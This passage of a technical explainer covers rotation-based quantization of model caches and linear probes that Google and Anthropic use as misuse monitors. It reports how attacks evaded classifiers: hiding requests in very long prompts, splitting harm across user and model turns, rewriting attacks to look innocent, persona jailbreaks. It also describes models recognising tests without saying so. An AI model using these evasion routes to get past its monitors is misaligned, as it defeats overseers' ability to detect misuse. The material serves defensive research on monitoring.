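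This also makes it possible to prove an upper limit on the error. With b bits per coordinate, the average squared error is at most 2.7/4ᵇ, so each extra bit divides the limit by four. Zandieh and colleagues also proved that every method has an average squared error of at least 1/4ᵇ on some vectors.

| Bits per coordinate | TurboQuant's squared error | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
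| 2 | 0.117 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Attention depends on dot products between queries and keys, which can be inaccurate even when the squared error is small. With one bit per coordinate, rounding shrinks these products to about 64% of their true value on average. A second version of TurboQuant uses one bit per coordinate to correct this, which makes the products right on average but noisier. With more bits the shrinkage fades, and the uncorrected version eventually becomes more accurate.

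On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.06 with both an uncompressed cache and 3.5 bits per number, and 49.44 with 2.5 bits. These results come from combining rotation with extra bits for coordinates with large outliers. In the 2.5-bit version, Zandieh and colleagues gave the 32 coordinates with the largest outliers 3 bits each and the other 96 2 bits each.

### Rotations in use in 2026

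TurboQuant attracted a lot of attention in 2026, and developers added rotations to widely used software for running models, including llama.cpp, which is popular on personal computers. *llama : rotate activations for better quantization* (ggerganov, 2026), by llama.cpp's lead developer, added a Hadamard rotation of queries, keys and values on 1 April. The rotation applies when the user chooses a quantized cache, unless they switch it off. The table shows perplexity.

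| Model and cache format | Without rotation | With rotation | 16-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 4-bit | 7.65 | 7.50 | 7.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 4-bit | 7.85 | 7.79 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 5-bit | 17.3 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 4-bit | 62.0 | 46.3 | 13.7 |

Rotation improved the results in every row, but the smallest model still did poorly at 4 bits. In another developer's test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, rotation slowed text generation by 7 to 12%.

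Companies that serve models to many users often run vLLM, another open-source program. According to its documentation, vLLM's TurboQuant option applies a Hadamard rotation to the keys. The documentation also credits two earlier papers with combining a rotation and fitted rounding levels. vLLM's *TurboQuant KV Cache Compression* describes a version for Apple computers that makes the cache 2.5 to 5 times smaller.

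*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques, May 2026) is the most thorough independent test. It tested vLLM's version of TurboQuant on four models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. It compared this version with FP8, an 8-bit format that needs no rotation and that recent chips can compute with directly. Throughput here is the amount of text Llama 3.3 70B processed per second.

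| Cache format | Tokens that fit, compared with 16 bits | Loss of accuracy | Throughput, compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2 times | Negligible | About the same |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | Up to 3.4 times | 1 to 4 points on most benchmarks | 75% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | Up to 3.7 times | Up to about 20 points | 66% |

The 3-bit losses were largest on hard mathematics and programming problems, where the model writes long answers, and on very long inputs. Zandieh and colleagues saw almost no loss at similar sizes. This may be because their tests were less demanding, but vLLM's version also differs from theirs. TurboQuant is slower because the program has to convert the cache back to 16 bits before computing attention.

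TurboQuant can still help when memory runs out. When many requests reached Llama 3.3 70B at once, the slowest 1% waited at least about 17 seconds for a first token with an uncompressed cache. That threshold fell below 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant and to 1.3 seconds with FP8. Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 as the default, which seems right unless memory is very tight.

The chip company AMD simplified TurboQuant when adapting it for its own hardware. It replaced the random rotation with a Hadamard one, which was faster and more accurate, and dropped the one-bit correction from the default 4-bit version because it didn't improve accuracy. That fits Zandieh and colleagues' finding that the correction matters less as the number of bits grows. In a related system, AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* keeps the first two and last two attention layers in 16 bits, since they are the most sensitive,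 and stores the 58 layers between them in 4 bits.

The best-documented consumer product is Phi Silica, a small model built into Windows on Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs. According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024), the model uses QuaRot with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but keeps 4 to 8 of its 128 weight matrices in 8 bits. Quantizing the weights lowered the average score on 12 tests from 65.0% to 61.5%. The loss was under one point on everyday physics but nine points on college computer science. Microsoft has since updated Phi Silica, apparently in April 2026, but it is unclear from the notice, *KB5090935*, whether the model still uses QuaRot.

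### What a single coordinate means

QuaRot and SpinQuant can rotate a model's activations because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in the model's computation. A finding about one coordinate would therefore not carry over to the rotated model.

Directions and shapes do carry over. If a probe reads a concept along direction w, the rotated probe Rw gives the same score on the rotated activation, because

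(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

A researcher who wants to use an existing probe or sparse autoencoder on a rotated model therefore has to rotate it as well.

The outliers do show that training treats some coordinates differently. Liu and colleagues found that a random rotation reduced kurtosis from over 200 to about 3 in every layer. If training treated all coordinates alike, kurtosis should have been low before the rotation. Two parts of ordinary training could cause the difference. RMSNorm learns a separate factor for each coordinate, and the common optimiser Adam adjusts its step size separately for each weight. A coordinate can therefore stand out for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

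The direction of an outlier may still matter to the model. In the worked example, rotation turns the large first entry into four moderate ones but preserves the vector's length and its angle to every other vector rotated the same way. Rotation therefore makes the outlier easier to store while preserving any role it has in the computation.

None of this applies to the readable neurons, which lie in the MLP layers and not in the residual stream.

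## Straight-line probes in Gemini and Claude

A probe detects a particular kind of content, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, so it depends on what a direction means, unlike the rotations that compress a model. Google and Anthropic have both put probes into products to detect misuse.

### Reusing activations

To check a conversation for misuse, a company can have a second language model read it. If that model is about as capable as the first, this can double the cost. A probe avoids most of the expense because the first model has to compute activations for every token anyway. The simplest design gives each token a linear score and averages the scores over all n tokens:

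score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b

If the score exceeds a threshold, the company can block the request or check it more closely.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate model. For a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

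### Gemini and very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble ordinary security work, so false alarms are a constant risk. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 training examples were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. When the researchers hid attacks in very long prompts, the averaging probe missed 99% of them.

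For example, suppose each harmful token scores 10 and every other token scores −1. If 100 of a prompt's 300 tokens are harmful, the average is 2.7. If the same 100 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because a million tokens give a million chances for a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise. Their selected probe passes each activation through a small MLP, computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest result:

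score = the maximum over windows of (Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and aⱼ is a weight that the probe computes from the activation, much as an attention head does. The full probe has ten such heads.

In the table, the overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
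|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention in ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second reader | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the new design but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that did about as well as the selected probe.

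The best arrangement was a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, though the error bars were wide, and cost about a fiftieth as much. When another model rewrote attacks to look innocent, the selected probe still missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't say which design was deployed. If it resembles their best designs, which contain a small MLP, it isn't strictly linear.

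In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind researchers, one of the Gemini study's co-authors recommends using a language model rather than a probe for most classification tasks. The exceptions include cases where speed and cost matter most, such as when a company screens all its traffic.

### Claude's two-stage check

Anthropic's probe is linear in the strict sense. The company's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's messages and another for Claude's. Attackers could get past it by making each side look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an "exchange classifier", a language model that reads both sides together. This was harder to get past but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a first stage that needed little compute to put in front of it.

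Their probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and applies a single set of weights to it. In the 46-layer example, that vector has about 188,000 numbers. Probes that read fewer layers miss more attacks.

The probe has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer often has a harmless opening, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score there too. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by e^z, where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. If the averaged scores at three tokens are −2, 0 and 3, those tokens get less than 1%, about 5% and about 95% of the weight. A harmless opening with a low score therefore has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages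 it.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious weakness is that an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

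| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving relative to the exchange classifier. The saving is about eightfold relative to the two-stage system without a probe. Only 5.5% of traffic went on to the second stage.

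The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. It includes justified refusals, so the rate of false ones can't be higher. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% published for the earlier system, but in their own table that kind of system has a rate of only 0.073%. Apart from the oldest, both systems without a probe refused fewer requests than the new one. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, too few to show which is more robust. The probe's clear advantage is that it takes little compute.

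### What the companies have said since

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic extended the approach in February 2026 by releasing Claude Opus 4.6 with six new probes to detect cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that these probes flag possible misuse in real time.

Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which adds a short instruction after each response so that Claude writes a brief verdict. Like a probe, this takes little extra compute because it reuses work the model has already done, in this case the conversation's key-value cache. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the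 high-priority ones. Unlike a probe, it also gives a one-sentence reason.

Self-assessment supplements the other classifiers. It is unclear whether Anthropic's newest models still have a linear probe as the first stage, or which probe Gemini now uses. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that monitors that read activations have become more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

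### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can also use a straight direction to control a model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the directions that separate a chatbot's usual persona from other characters it can play. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role, then ran PCA on all the role vectors.

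In all three models, the first PCA direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultants and reviewers. Each model's ordinary Assistant persona was near the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation for the Assistant minus the average for the other roles. In the middle layers, its cosine similarity to the first PCA direction was above 0.71.

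The researchers tracked the models' positions on this axis through simulated conversations. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away from that end. A model further from the Assistant end was more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

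To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h → h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. With τ = 5, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5 and one at position 8 stays where it is, whereas linear steering would move both.

Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Without capping, prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers worked 65 to 89% of the time. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, so many of these prompts would still work. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall. The researchers chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well capping works. Capping also helped in replayed conversations where the models had encouraged delusions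 or isolation in a simulated user.

Capping doesn't seem to have been used outside research. Lu and colleagues tested only open models without reasoning training and describe production use as an open challenge. They also call the assumption of a single straight direction for the persona "likely flawed". *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of personas, uses a similar axis only to measure other changes.

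### Straight and curved boundaries

A linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, while an MLP probe can learn a curved one. If the MLP probe performs much better, the model may represent the probed property nonlinearly. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets such a gap this way.

Kramár and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on 12 public datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The median AUC was 0.944 for linear probes from earlier work and 0.975 for the best nonlinear designs. The nonlinear probes also combined tokens differently, so curvature may not explain the gain. Training mattered more than either of these differences, since a linear probe they trained with settings meant for larger probes reached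 only 0.814.

Other comparisons found even less benefit from curved probes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), MLP probes for a word's dictionary form and grammatical ending rarely beat linear ones in English, Chinese, German, French or Russian. Turkish was an exception in several model families. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as a training signal to make models less harmful. A single linear probe and a set of 16 curved ones gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability.

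A developer can also combine probes that draw straight and curved boundaries. As Kramár and colleagues describe it, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) uses a sequence of probes that need increasing amounts of computation. The later ones add products of activation entries, which allow a curved boundary, and the system can reserve them for difficult cases.

Linear probes fail on some properties. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines whether probes can detect when a model treats a conversation as a test without mentioning it in its output. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. One direction reached 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. This could be because the representation is curved or because the training examples differed too much from the benchmarks.

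### Detecting a concept and explaining it

A linear probe can succeed even when the representation of a concept is curved. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the probe's direction points at Monday. Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other days, although the probe contains no information about the circle. In the plane of the circle, a straight boundary fails only for groups of days that aren't consecutive, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

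A misuse detector can work without this knowledge. It has to rank harmful requests above harmless ones, using little compute and raising few false alarms, and it can use any signal that accompanies harm. That signal may change when the traffic changes, as it did when Gemini's prompts became longer. An explanation has to establish how a concept's values are arranged and whether later layers use that arrangement. Lu and colleagues came closer to an explanation, because pushing activations along their axis changed which roles the models adopted. But the same push could have worked if the personas lay along a curve that the straight direction roughly followed.

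Anthropic has also used a tool that produces descriptions rather than scores. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude treated a conversation as a test without saying so. A probe would have found these only if someone had trained it to. The descriptions are trained to allow accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that they are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Each description also requires running a full language model, which is more practical for an audit than for screening every token of a product's traffic.
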